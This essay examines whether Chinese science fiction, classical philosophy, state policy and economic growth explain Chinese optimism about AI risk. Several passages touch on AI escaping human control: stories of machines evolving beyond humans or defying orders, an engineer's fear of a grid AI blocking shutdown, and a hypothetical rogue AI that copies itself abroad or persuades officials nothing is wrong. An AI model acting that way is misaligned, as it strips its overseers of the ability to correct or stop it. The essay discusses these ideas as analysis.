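# Chinese Science Fiction and Popular Culture and Attitudes to AI Risk in China

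## Background: Chinese science fiction and the kinds of AI risk

Surveys find that people in China view artificial intelligence (AI) far more favourably than people in the United States and much of Europe do. One common explanation is that Chinese fiction presents AI as a helper, while Western audiences have grown up with stories about machines that turn on their makers.

Official documents show a contrast similar to the one in opinion polls. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of Chinese and European Union guidelines on AI ethics, found that the European drafters wrote for sceptical users and tried to reassure them with protective rules, while the Chinese drafters mostly suggested directions for development. For example, the European drafters wrote that development "must be fair", while the Chinese drafters asked developers to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible".

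### What people may fear from AI

AI risk means any harm from AI, and the phrase covers fears that have little to do with one another.

Present harms are harms AI already causes in ordinary use, such as lost jobs, lost privacy and deception. A call-centre worker may expect to lose her job to a chatbot within the year and still find the idea of a machine revolt silly.

Misuse is deliberate harm by people who use AI as a tool. A father who worries that swindlers will clone his daughter's voice is afraid of the swindlers. The cloning program is a problem because it does what its user intends, whoever that is. He may still feel quite calm about other uses of AI, such as chatbots in call centres.

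Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. An engineer may fear that an AI system running a power grid will block attempts to shut the system down. She might still trust the people around her with the technology and expect nothing worse than a long blackout.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Someone may put the chance of AI causing this at one in a hundred, consider it the most important fact about AI, and worry very little about jobs because they think societies recover from unemployment. People who fear existential risk are often thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can.

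These categories overlap because existential risk describes how bad an outcome is, while misuse and loss of control describe how it comes about. If a small group used an obedient AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, that would be both misuse and an existential catastrophe, but not loss of control. This matters when interpreting polls, because people who say AI will do more good than harm have said almost nothing about whether they think humans could switch it off.

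### A genre with several beginnings

Science fiction reached China in the last decade of the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912, and its first promoters wanted it to be useful. In 1902 the reformer Liang Qichao called for a revolution in fiction and listed science fiction among the genres to encourage. At about the same time, the young Lu Xun, later one of China's most celebrated writers, was translating Jules Verne. *Hesitant Journey to the West* (Huss, 2000) recounts that Lu hoped to bring scientific knowledge to the public through fiction. Much of the early work was utopian, but *A Tale of Moon Colonists* (1904–1905) eventually raises the fear that a superior lunar civilisation will conquer the Earth and that a still stronger race will then conquer the Moon, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *China*.

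In the *Preface* to a collection of translated stories, the literary scholar Mingwei Song (2012) counts only three booms in the genre's history: 1902 to 1911, 1978 to 1982, and one that began at the start of this century. The gaps between them were so long that each generation learned little from the one before and took its models from abroad. This makes it hard to trace today's attitudes to an unbroken national tradition of science fiction, though older myths and philosophies may have been passed down in other ways.

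After the Communist victory in 1949, Chinese science fiction took its foreign models from the Soviet Union. Publishers treated the genre as a branch of children's literature and renamed it "science fantasy fiction", after the Russian term. The scholar Wu Dingbo, cited in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, found that the stories repeatedly taught some natural science, were set in a near future that young readers could expect to see, and featured scientists whose patriotism and optimism resolved the conflicts. During the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966 to 1976, science fiction disappeared altogether.

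Chinese science fiction came back in 1978, when the government made science and technology central to its plans for modernising the country. Huss reports that more than 800 stories were published in about five years and that there were as many as 20 magazines. The World of Chinese's *sci fi with socialist characteristics* (2014) puts sales of one hopeful series by Ye Yonglie, the dominant writer of the time, at over three million copies. The portrayal of thinking machines also changed in these years. The scholar Wu Yan described the robots and "electronic brains" of earlier stories as obedient servants that taught people, at a 2020 seminar summarised in the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*. Writers of the revival began to ask what moral rules such machines should follow, and later generations worried about machines that hide their intentions or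 rebel.

The cheap magazine stories of the period show that it is risky to infer attitudes directly from fiction. In *Displaced Fantasy*, Kunze examines a popular type in which police catch foreign spies with mind-reading gadgets and the characters accept the surveillance without qualms. Kunze thinks their cheerfulness is a symptom of the trauma caused by mass surveillance under Mao, although a quick reader might mistake it for enthusiasm for technology.

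A political campaign in 1983 ended the revival, and only one science fiction magazine survived it. That magazine was renamed *Science Fiction World* in 1991, and the genre recovered around it. Its editor, Yang Xiao, told a Beijing conference in 1997 that science fiction in developed nations had turned to the dire consequences of technology, while Chinese science fiction still had a "burning enthusiasm" for it. Her view is close to the modern claim about Chinese stories, and she was well placed to know. But in September of that year her magazine printed a story by Chen Lan in which computer life-forms evolve faster than humans, take over the network and turn their attention to the world outside.

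Liu Cixin, a power-station engineer, published *The Three-Body Problem* in the magazine in 2006. It is the first novel in a trilogy about contact with a hostile alien civilisation. In 2015 it won the Hugo Award, the best-known international prize for science fiction. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, credits that win with bringing science fiction into the country's cultural mainstream. Another Liu story was the basis for the film *The Wandering Earth* (2019), in which humanity fits the planet with engines to escape a dying Sun. A sequel appeared in 2023, and an artificial intelligence called MOSS plays a large part in both films. According to *Beijing's new passion for science fiction* (Ferrario, 2026), the 2019 film was the fifth most profitable in Chinese history. Ferrario also wrongly calls it the first Chinese science fiction film; *Death Ray on a Coral Island*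 came out in 1980.

### How stories reach people

Magazines reach the fewest people. *Science Fiction World* does not publish exact print runs, so Lü and Fang (2025) compiled circulation figures from yearbooks and other records for *1991—2006 年《科幻世界》科幻文学生产机制发展流变研究*, a study of how the magazine built up its writers. Monthly circulation rose from 32,000 in 1993 to about 361,000 in 2000, helped by a lucky coincidence in 1999, when the essay topic in the national university entrance examination was what would happen if memories could be transplanted, just as the magazine ran two pieces on that theme. Circulation later fell and settled at around 100,000. That is very small for China, but the magazine matters because authors make their names there with short stories and then move on to novels, which film studios sometimes pick up.

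Web fiction, meaning novels published online in instalments, operates on a much larger scale. CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告*, the official survey of internet use, counted 526 million users in December 2025, or 46.7% of everyone online, down from 575 million a year earlier. Readers can choose among more than 33 million works, according to Xinhua (2026), the state news agency. One fantasy serial mentioned by Rule in *The Cold Window Guide to Chinese Internet Literature* ran to 2,373 chapters between 2014 and 2016, an average of more than two a day. An author who publishes this way learns what readers think of one chapter before writing the next.

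Most of those 526 million people probably come for other genres. Chen and Yao (2026), in *《2026 中国科幻产业报告》解读*, a summary of the annual report on the science fiction industry, put revenue from science fiction on the web at 3.48 billion yuan in 2025, more than double the previous year's. Xinhua's *China's online literature market maintains robust growth in 2025* (2026) put revenue from all online reading at 50.21 billion yuan. These figures suggest that science fiction's share was roughly 7%, though they come from different research teams. Adaptations of web fiction earned far more than reading, at 367.61 billion yuan, so many people meet these plots as television series, cartoons or micro-dramas, which are very short video serials and alone have 664 million users.

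Science fiction films took 8.14 billion yuan in Chinese cinemas in 2025, or 15.7% of the national box office. If a ticket costs about 40 yuan, that is some 200 million admissions. According to Chen and Yao, only seven of the 39 films released were Chinese, and those seven took 1.04 billion yuan, roughly an eighth of the total. The one Chen and Yao single out belongs to *Boonie Bears*, a cartoon series for children. The Chinese share would be larger in a year with a new *Wandering Earth* film. Still, people who paid to see science fiction in Chinese cinemas in 2025 usually saw a foreign film, so any theory based on what Chinese audiences watch has to include imports.

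The press often cites a much larger number. Yang (2026) reported in *Sci-fi revenue reaches 126.1 billion yuan* that science fiction earned that amount in 2025. This total is a poor guide to the reach of stories about AI because more than 60% of it comes from video games, and the tourism portion includes rides at Universal's resort in Beijing and Disney's in Shanghai.

### From stories to attitudes

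The claim that fiction shapes Chinese attitudes to AI bundles together three questions, and it needs a yes to each of them:

1. Do Chinese stories portray AI differently from Western ones?
2. Do Chinese attitudes to AI differ from Western attitudes, and about which kinds of risk?
3. Do the different stories cause the different attitudes?

The Chinese science fiction that foreigners know is a skewed sample, which makes portrayals harder to compare. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that several works representing the genre abroad are unavailable in China, while Ye Yonglie's detective stories, which state newspapers printed in runs of millions, are almost unknown in English.

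People most often skip the question of whether fiction shapes attitudes to AI or merely matches them. Influence can also run from audience to author, especially in web fiction, where a writer who misjudges the mood loses readers within days. Something else may also drive both. Dong Renwei, an 84-year-old science fiction writer, told Science and Technology Daily that any country going through rapid technological development is bound to have flourishing science fiction. If Dong is right, growth could make both the stories and the public hopeful without either influencing the other. People also learn about AI by using it. CNNIC counted 602 million users of generative AI (programs that produce text, images and other material on request) in December 2025, which is more than the number of web fiction readers and up from about 249 million users a year before.

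There are three rival answers to these questions. The cultural account is that Chinese stories and traditions present AI as a helper and so make people fear it less. The state-and-growth account is that government direction and fast-rising living standards explain the optimism and also shape the fiction. The sceptical account is that Chinese stories and Chinese feelings about AI differ less from Western ones than people claim.

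Judging between them involves asking where the danger in each story comes from, not just whether the robot is nice. It can come from the machine's own aims, its orders, or the society that uses it. Chen Lan's computer life-forms pursue their own aims, so theirs is a story about loss of control. In a 1980 story that Kunze describes, a professor in "a certain developed country" builds a mind-reading computer and discovers through it a world full of lies. The machine works perfectly, and the problem is the society. MOSS is harder to classify. In the 2019 film, according to the Berggruen Institute summary, MOSS calculates that the rational course is to abandon the people on Earth. Viewers who think MOSS was faithfully carrying out its orders will have a different worry from those who think it had escaped human control.

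It also matters who ends the danger, if anyone does. If a government agency stops the rogue system, a reader could finish the book more afraid of AI but also more confident in the authorities, and might then give a pollster an optimistic answer about the technology.

The last thing to check is what role AI has at the end of the story. Two stories can have the same frightening middle, but one may end with the machine destroyed and a law against building another, while the other ends with the machine repaired and back at work under stricter rules. Both show that AI can be dangerous, but only the first presents giving it up as the solution.

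## The view that Chinese stories taught people to see AI as a helper

The cultural account has a literary version and a philosophical one. In the literary version, Chinese people grew up reading about friendly robots and so expect AI to be friendly. In the philosophical version, Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought does not set humans above everything else, so a machine that outdoes them seems less threatening. People often treat the two as one argument, but they rest on different evidence and contradict each other in places.

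### Fung and Etienne's argument

Pascale Fung, an AI researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and the philosopher Hubert Etienne made the best-known case for the literary version of this view in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*. They used it to explain why the Chinese drafters of AI guidelines sounded much more relaxed than the European ones. Fung (2021) gives safety as an example in a short version of the argument, *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* The European drafters asked for a "fall back plan" and treated loss of control as irreversible, while the Chinese drafters wrote that developers should keep improving safety.

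Their explanation goes like this:

1. Popular culture shapes what people think about AI.
2. Western audiences absorbed decades of cyberpunk (science fiction of advanced technology and social breakdown, in which rebels fight companies or governments) and of films about machines in revolt.
3. Mainland China was largely closed to such works before the 1980s, and its readers had Soviet-influenced stories for children instead.
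4. Robots in those stories were assistants, so Chinese people came to think of AI as an assistant.

They cite Young and Carpenter's survey experiment on science fiction and "killer robots" for the first step. For the second, Fung lists *Blade Runner*, *The Matrix* and the television series *Black Mirror*, and contrasts their rebellious machines with the "pets and companions" of the Chinese vision.

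Fung is partly describing herself. In a 2022 Carnegie Council interview, *Can You Code Empathy?*, she recalled growing up in Shanghai and reading, at seven or eight, a book about a future with helpful robots, shopping from home and no flu. She decided she could not wait for this future and wanted to build the robots herself. Xueting Ni, who also spent her childhood in China and later edited an anthology of Chinese science fiction, told Imaginize World that the first science fiction she remembers reading was Russian. Neither is a typical reader, since both made careers out of what they read, but their memories match what Fung and Etienne say about children's books.

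Fung and Etienne report that a Chinese surveillance system is called Skynet. In the *Terminator* films, Skynet is the military AI that tries to exterminate humanity, so the name suggests that Chinese officials either did not think of the films or did not mind the association.

The example is weaker evidence than it seems. The Chinese name, Tianwang, means "heaven's net" and echoes a line in the *Daodejing*, the founding text of Daoism. Chinese speakers quote the line to say that wrongdoers will not escape. Western officials have also used the name Skynet. Britain's armed forces have had Skynet satellites since 1969, and the US National Security Agency gave the name to a programme that searched phone records for terrorist suspects, long after the first *Terminator* film came out.

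### How well the premises hold up

The claim about Soviet-influenced children's stories is historically sound, and *Little Smarty Travels to the Future*, a study of a famous Chinese children's novel, confirms the Soviet influence.

The third step describes a closed China, but the number of living people who grew up in it falls every year. Someone who turned ten in 1980 is now 56. Most younger Chinese people could see American films while growing up, and Fung and Etienne themselves say that Chinese audiences flock to Hollywood productions. Foreign fiction has influenced Chinese authors too. According to a summary of a 2020 seminar by the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, it is hard to exaggerate how much *Black Mirror* has influenced recent Chinese fiction about AI. Fung blames the same series, among other works, for Western wariness. If frightening stories make people wary, younger Chinese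 people should be closer to Western opinion than their parents are.

A defender of this view can reply that the first stories people hear matter most, and that later ones only add to an impression already formed. After her family moved to Hong Kong, Fung became a *Star Trek* fan and immersed herself in the kind of dystopian science fiction that is supposed to put people off robots, but she still went on to build machines that respond to human emotion. Her life is consistent with the reply, but it is equally consistent with neither kind of fiction having much effect on her opinions.

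The account works better as an explanation of the guidelines than of public opinion. Many of the senior scientists and officials of 2019, when both sets of guidelines came out, were children in the 1960s and 1970s. But Fung mentions that these people also share training as engineers, which she uses to explain why Chinese and European principles have so much in common. An engineering education could make someone optimistic about machines even without the influence of robots in children's books.

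Another problem with blaming cyberpunk is that much of it is about powerful people misusing technology that works as intended. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* are about loss of control, but in *Blade Runner* the rebels are artificial people whom a company makes for slave labour and the police hunt down. A viewer could easily end up more afraid of the company than of the androids. Fung partly recognises this wider theme when she says in the interview that the dystopian vision extends to high technology and government in general. It also fits her finding that the drafters of the European guidelines wanted to protect personal data from companies and the state, while the Chinese drafters had only companies in mind. Cyberpunk might therefore help to explain why Europeans distrust the people who control AI, which is different from expecting the AI to rebel.

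### Japan

Japan is the most awkward case for the idea that dystopian stories make a public wary of AI, and Fung and Etienne raise it themselves. They describe Japan as rich in dystopian fiction, such as *Akira*, the 1988 animated film in which a teenager with psychic powers devastates a future Tokyo. But they also describe the Japanese as fairly optimistic about AI.

One reply is that *Akira* is a dystopia without a robot villain. Japanese audiences could be gloomy about governments, science and cities and still be fond of robots, which are often heroes in Japanese comics, such as Astro Boy. In a 2022 interview that supports this reply, Fung groups Japan and South Korea with China as places where people grew up with machines helping them, and describes elderly Japanese owners begging Sony to keep supporting its discontinued robot dogs.

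I think this reply succeeds, but it changes the argument.

 

Japan had no closed decades like those in the third step, so stories about friendly robots must be able to shape attitudes even where frightening stories are also available. It would then matter little that mainland China missed *Blade Runner*. A defender of the view would have to show that friendly robots are more common in East Asian fiction than in Western fiction, which has its own, such as R2-D2 and WALL-E.

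Some scholars now explain the contrast differently. In a Domino Theory article published after China's 2025 Spring Festival television gala, Virginia Conn, who studies Chinese science fiction and socialist technology, said that robot uprisings appear much less often in Chinese stories than in American ones. She and Nathaniel Isaacson think the history of slavery makes Americans nervous about handing housework even to a machine. Chinese socialism, by contrast, promised to free people from housework so they could take jobs. In *Little Smarty Travels to the Future* (1978), a robot called Iron Egg does all the chores, which frees the mother to be a researcher.

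This version has the advantage of not depending on what Chinese people were unable to watch. However, American slavery cannot explain European fears. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), which ended with the robots wiping out humanity.

### The argument from Chinese philosophy

Bing Song, director of the Berggruen Institute's China Center, is the main advocate of the philosophical version. From late 2017 the institute brought Chinese philosophers together with AI scientists, and their discussions led to a Chinese book in 2020 and an English edition, *Intelligence and Wisdom* (Song, 2021), with essays by nine philosophers. Song wants to explain why there has been "much less panic" about existential risk from AI in China than in the West.

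Song gives three reasons in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*. The first is that none of the three main Chinese traditions treats humans as supreme. Confucians and Daoists inherited a view of the universe as heaven, earth and humanity together, in which people are part of nature and bound by its laws. Buddhists teach that all sentient beings are equal. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so people who know these stories are used to the idea of beings more capable than themselves, and could see AI as another such being. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to ask whether AI systems might be companions or friends.

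Song's next reason is that the *I Ching*, the ancient book of divination on which Confucians and Daoists both drew, treats constant change as normal. Someone who expects everything to change may be less disturbed by the arrival of AI. Finally, all three traditions ask people to examine and improve themselves. On this view, humans may be the real problem, because people who do not reflect on their own morals will not build a moral AI.

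*Do AIs Long for a Self-Generating World?* attributes a related argument, based on religion, to a scholar named Yao. Yao argues that the Jewish and Christian creation story makes humans the servants of their maker, and that a master always half expects the servants to revolt. When people raised on that story create something intelligent, they see themselves as the master and imagine that their creation hates them.

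Song has continued to develop her case. In a 2025 lecture at the University of Tokyo, she asked which worldviews shape AI systems and whether there are alternatives. Cheng (2026), in *Reconsidering Intelligence*, makes a different Buddhist argument, separating the intelligence of machines from *prajñā*, the wisdom of the human mind. A reader could also find this reassuring, but for nearly the opposite of Song's reason, since it means humans have something that machines lack.

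Song's own essay contains the same tension. She reports that many Chinese philosophers are not convinced that machines will surpass human intelligence. Someone who thinks this will never happen can feel calm about it without Daoist ideas about immortals. Better AI should weaken calm that rests on this disbelief without affecting calm that comes from accepting the prospect of superhuman machines.

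It is also unclear why a modest view of humanity's place would keep anyone from fearing extinction. A Buddhist who regards humans as one kind of sentient being among many can still object to all humans dying. The argument is more convincing if people dread AI because it would take away their status as the cleverest beings on Earth, since people who never claimed that status have less to lose.

It is also unclear how these ideas would reach a person answering a survey. Song admits that the human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, and science fiction did not always pass the older philosophy on to its readers. *Integrating Humans with Machines* (2024), a study of Chinese stories from the early 1960s, found that the writers kept stressing the boundary between humans and machines, and linked this to socialist ideas about human consciousness and labour. These relatively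 human-centred stories come from the same era as the ones Fung and Etienne credit with making robots friendly. Yao's argument also fits early Chinese stories poorly, because it traces fear of revolt to the relation of master and servant, and the robots in those stories were obedient servants.

### What the classics say about machines

The classical texts contain plenty of hostility to machinery. Zhang Baichun, a historian of science, told a workshop summarised in the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* that Mohist, Daoist and Confucian scholars were all apprehensive about it. *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* starts from the best-known case, a story in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets an old man watering his garden by hand and recommends a well-sweep, a lever for raising water. The gardener says he knows about the device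 but would be ashamed to use it, because people who rely on machines develop a "machine heart".

*Peculiar Devices* (Sun 2025), a history of robots in ancient China, adds a line from the *Daodejing* that blames sharp tools for disorder in the state, and a passage from the Confucian *Book of Rites* that prescribes death for people who confuse the masses with strange devices. Sun also notes that Joseph Needham, the British historian of Chinese science, thought Confucianism and Daoism might have held back scientific exploration in China. Scholars have thus used the same traditions to explain both why China lacked enthusiasm for technology and why it now has so much, which is a reason to doubt the explanation.

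Defenders have a good answer to the quotations. The gardener worries about what the well-sweep will do to him, and the concern in the *Book of Rites* is public order. Neither concern is that the device will turn on its owner, so a person could share both without fearing loss of control. Lu's recent Chinese-language paper, *物物而不物於物*, similarly uses the *Zhuangzi* to warn that people may let AI erode their own agency, and ends by proposing principles for living alongside it.

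However, tales of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds in the Warring States period (475–221 BCE) did provoke worries about destruction beyond human control, according to *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, the introduction to a book on AI and Chinese thought.

Today's philosophers also disagree. Song says that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family duties at the centre of their ethics. Zhao Tingyang calls endless technological progress a possible "dangerous gamble" in the title of his essay, the first one listed in the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, an announcement of the Chinese edition. Big Think, an online magazine, warns that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions.

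### The performer who winked at the concubines

Bourne goes further than Song, arguing in *The Ancient Imagination Behind China's AI Ambition* that centuries-old stories underlie the rapid growth of AI in China. The most famous ancient Chinese robot story is in the *Liezi*, a Daoist collection. In *Liezi, Book 5*, translated by Lionel Giles in 1912, King Mu of Zhou is returning from a journey in the west when he receives a craftsman named Yan Shi, who introduces the man with him as his own handiwork. The figure sings when Yan Shi touches its chin and dances when he touches its hand, and the king can hardly believe it is not alive.

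Towards the end of the performance, the figure winks at the king's concubines and makes advances to them. The king is about to have Yan Shi killed, so the terrified craftsman takes the figure apart to show that it is made of leather, wood, glue and paint. The king examines the artificial organs and finds that the figure cannot speak without its heart, see without its liver or walk without its kidneys. He is delighted, wonders whether human skill can equal the Creator's, and takes the craftsman and the figure home.

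The wink supports the sceptics' view, because the figure seems to act on its own will when it flirts. Milburn (2025), who points this out in *Tang Dynasty Rhapsodies on Puppetry*, reads the story as an early exploration of a robot that has escaped human control, though she adds that the king and the craftsman quickly restore their authority. Milburn also shows that the story is a poor guide to native Chinese attitudes, since it derives from Indian tales in Buddhist scriptures and probably took its Chinese form in the fourth century CE, about 1,300 years after the real King Mu.

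How later Chinese writers used the story is more useful evidence. In the ninth century Lin Zi retold it in verse with an ordinary puppet on strings, and described the puppet's offending gestures as mistakes. Milburn finds this puppet much less threatening than the original. Another poet of the time, Xie Guan, wrote about a wooden woman who saves a besieged Chinese emperor. The enemy ruler's wife sees how beautiful she is, fears a rival, and persuades her husband to let the emperor go. The wooden woman is a helper, although she helps by deceiving people.

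On balance the *Liezi* story favours the defenders, because the king keeps the machine and nobody forbids Yan Shi to build another. But the king calms down after Yan Shi has taken it apart in front of him and the king himself has disabled its speech, sight and legs, not because he regards the performer as a fellow being or has grown up with friendly automata.

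## The view that the state and economic growth explain Chinese optimism

The state-and-growth account holds that people in China are hopeful about AI because earlier technologies made them richer, because AI is now cheap and useful, and because the government promotes it and silences some of its critics. On this account, hopeful science fiction comes out of the same conditions and adds little to the optimism, which can be explained without stories of friendly robots or Daoist immortals.

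This view combines two different explanations. If people are optimistic because of growth and useful products, they mean what they tell pollsters and have decent reasons for their optimism. If the cause is censorship, they may be hiding their doubts or may never have come across the bad news.

### Forty years of better lives

Nicholas Bequelin, a China specialist at Yale Law School, writes in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* that the Chinese economy grew roughly a hundredfold between the late 1970s and the early 2020s. Adjusted for inflation, the increase was around fortyfold. Bequelin stresses that most citizens could see the progress in their housing, health care, schools and trains.

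Vivian Wang's New York Times report *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) describes a woman who once walked five hours to buy a clock so that her children would get to school on time. She now has a smartphone and an online shopping addiction, and delivery drones fly over her flat. Her granddaughter, the technology writer Afra Wang, says AI looks like the next turn of "a wheel that has only ever spun forward". An American of the grandmother's age also saw computers and smartphones arrive, but probably already had basic household goods such as a clock.

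People with this history may support AI without being cheerful about it. Selina Xu, an analyst of Chinese technology, met successful entrepreneurs who remembered going hungry and eating meat once a year. She writes in *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*, published in The Ideas Letter, that their greatest fear is that AI could tip the country back into poverty and chaos, whether China adopts it too slowly or too fast. Chinese schoolchildren also learn a saying, inspired by Stalin, that backward countries get beaten, and someone who takes it seriously could want more AI while dreading it.

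The slowdown of the past few years is a problem for the growth explanation. Property prices have collapsed, salaries are stagnant and youth unemployment is close to 17%. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described 2025 as the first time since 2017 that China's technological confidence and its economic growth had moved in opposite directions. If people judged AI by the state of the economy, they should have become less enthusiastic about it. Yet Xu cites a Stanford study in which 84% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI, compared with 38% of Americans.

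A defender of the growth account can say that people judge technology by a lifetime of experience, which a few bad years do not outweigh. This is reasonable for people over 40, but less convincing for a 23-year-old graduate who has known smartphones since primary school and cannot find a job. It could still hold if she took her view of technology from her parents, but the growth account would then depend on early impressions surviving later experience, as the argument about children's robot stories does.

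The two accounts predict different attitudes in other countries. If growth explains the optimism, people in any country that has become richer quickly should be hopeful about AI, whatever stories they grew up with.

### Free apps and the AI Plus plan

Chinese companies have put AI into the apps people already use. The New York Times describes assistants that suggest where to eat in mapping apps and compare shoes in shopping apps, and medical chatbots that save patients from queuing at the hospital. Most leading Chinese models are free to use, and companies have given away money and luxury cars to get people to download their apps. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, told the newspaper that people already feel the benefits, while unemployment and inequality still seem remote.

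However, using AI does not always make people like it. Xu mentions a 2026 Gallup poll of young Americans, who use AI often. Only 18% felt hopeful about it, and their anger was rising. Chinese and American users may get different things from AI, or may have started with different expectations.

*AI Actress Ad Pulled, Baihaitun Disrupts Shanghai and Cicada Meme Bugs Huawei* (Koetse, August 2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were raising their prices after a period of attracting users with cheap access. DeepSeek, known for having the cheapest model, announced that it would charge software developers more for access. If low prices explain much of the public's goodwill toward AI, that goodwill should weaken as the increases reach ordinary users.

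The government wants AI to spread much further. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan usually called AI Plus, which covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets targets of 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for "smart terminal devices" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users). The devices include AI-equipped phones, cars, home appliances and watches, so a household could count towards the target by replacing an old phone. Newspapers often describe the targets more broadly, as the share of Chinese society that AI should reach.

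Local governments have tried to outdo the national plan. Chongqing, for example, set the 70% target for 2026 and added one of 80% for 2027. Bequelin explains that officials have a reason to chase such targets because their careers depend on measurable results. Some Chinese experts think the rush has gone too far. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports their complaint that provinces are competing in a fragmented way. It also quotes the Party secretary of Guangxi, a province with little connection to the AI industry, insisting that Guangxi "cannot be absent".

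AI Plus is too recent to have created Chinese optimism. Before it, the accounting firm KPMG had published its 2025 survey of 47 countries, in which 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. A stronger argument for the state-and-growth view starts in 2017, when the government announced that China should become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ministries, banks, universities and companies have been working towards that goal since then.

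### What critics cannot publish or organise

The State Council ended the AI Plus document by telling officials to strengthen "propaganda and guidance" and so build "a broad and cohesive social consensus". This is unusually direct evidence that the government is trying to shape opinion about AI, but it does not show that the attempt is working.

Officials also remove unwelcome material. According to The New York Times, self-driving car crashes drew wide attention online before censors removed posts about them, and state media likened taxi drivers worried about their jobs to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) adds that censors removed articles in which writers asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", cut off from the rest of the world, and warned that AI would lower the quality of creative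 work. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that debate in China is quiet because it is controlled, and that observers should not take public acceptance at face value.

Censorship could affect a poll by changing what respondents know. Someone who never sees the censored posts about crashes, for example, will sincerely tell a pollster that self-driving cars are safe. Censorship could also make respondents conceal their worries, but that seems unlikely for a question as mild as whether AI does more good than harm.

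China also has no independent unions, and Yaqiu Wang describes how the government has dismantled the advocacy groups, legal campaigns and investigative journalism that might turn private complaints into public pressure. In 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against the driverless taxis of Baidu, a Chinese technology company. Their letter saying that street-hailed taxis were "on the brink of extinction" circulated across the country, but the use of driverless taxis continued to grow. American taxi drivers with the same complaint could have gone to a union with lawyers and a press office.

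The lack of unions explains why there are few protests better than it explains poll results, since people can tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good without a union to organise them. But campaigners also influence opinion by supplying arguments. Americans who worry about data centres or chatbots for children often picked up the worry from an organisation that works on the issue full time, and Chinese people have far fewer chances to hear from such groups.

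Chinese company founders also say less about how AI will transform or endanger the world than the people building it in the United States, who are among the most outspoken on the subject. Elon Musk predicts that work will become optional, and Anthropic has published scenarios for global AI leadership. When asked why he builds humanoid robots, Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, says that it makes money. Yaqiu Wang attributes this modesty to founders' memories of Jack Ma of Alibaba, who largely vanished from public view for five years after he criticised financial regulators. Whatever the reason, Chinese newspaper readers are less likely to see a famous chief executive warn that his own product could end civilisation.

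But censors do not suppress every worry about AI. Yaqiu Wang says that people can discuss scams and lost jobs, particularly when they present them as matters of responsible governance. Wang adds that a recent court ruling against a company that fired a man because AI could do his job received wide attention. Loss of control and existential risk are not taboo either. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI, including *AI 2027*, a scenario with one version that ends in human extinction. The summaries were credible and urgent, but they often left out competition with the United States and the Communist Party's control.

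Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and regards foreign calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. But the known cases of censorship mostly concern present harms and state power. For example, Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan, who had criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway, later warned that a national online identity system would expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Censorship therefore better explains why people in China worry little about surveillance than why they worry little about an AI that nobody can switch off.

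### Confidence that the government would step in

Some people in China are calm about AI because they trust the regulator. Parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys and learning tools because they believed the government would not allow models to produce anything harmful. Bequelin argues more broadly that because the Party says it leads everything, people see AI as a tool under someone's control and hold the Party responsible for its effects on society, whereas Americans have no comparable institution to hold responsible.

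The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) gives an extreme version of this view, suggesting that if an AI went rogue, Beijing could shut it down, cut off the internet and arrest those responsible. This is a journalist's illustration, not official policy, but it shows that the confidence depends on the state being able to stop a rogue AI. Strict government is a sensible reason to worry less about a careless toy company, but it offers much less protection against an AI that has copied itself to computers abroad or persuaded officials that nothing is wrong.

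Trust in the government also does not make people obey it. In 2026, thousands of people queued outside technology companies for help installing OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's phone or laptop, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The state had issued several warnings about OpenClaw's security. The essay attributes the rush to a fear of missing "the last bus", created partly by the mass layoffs of the 1990s. The queues are evidence that the public does not simply take its view of AI from the authorities.

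### Banning and promoting science fiction

The state has changed Chinese science fiction directly, first by suppressing it. In October 1983 the Party launched a campaign against "spiritual pollution", its name for Western liberal ideas, pornography and other influences it considered corrupting. Critics already accused science fiction authors of spreading false science, and the campaign gave these critics official backing. It lasted only a few months, but publishers avoided the genre for years afterwards. Ferrario writes that the Party kept science fiction out of cinemas and bookshops until the late 1980s. This is a slight exaggeration, because one magazine survived.

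The campaign shows that the Party could control how much science fiction people read. But it does not fit the idea that the Party used the genre to make people love technology, because much of the science fiction that disappeared was hopeful, including Ye Yonglie's bestselling series, which had promised children a wonderful future.

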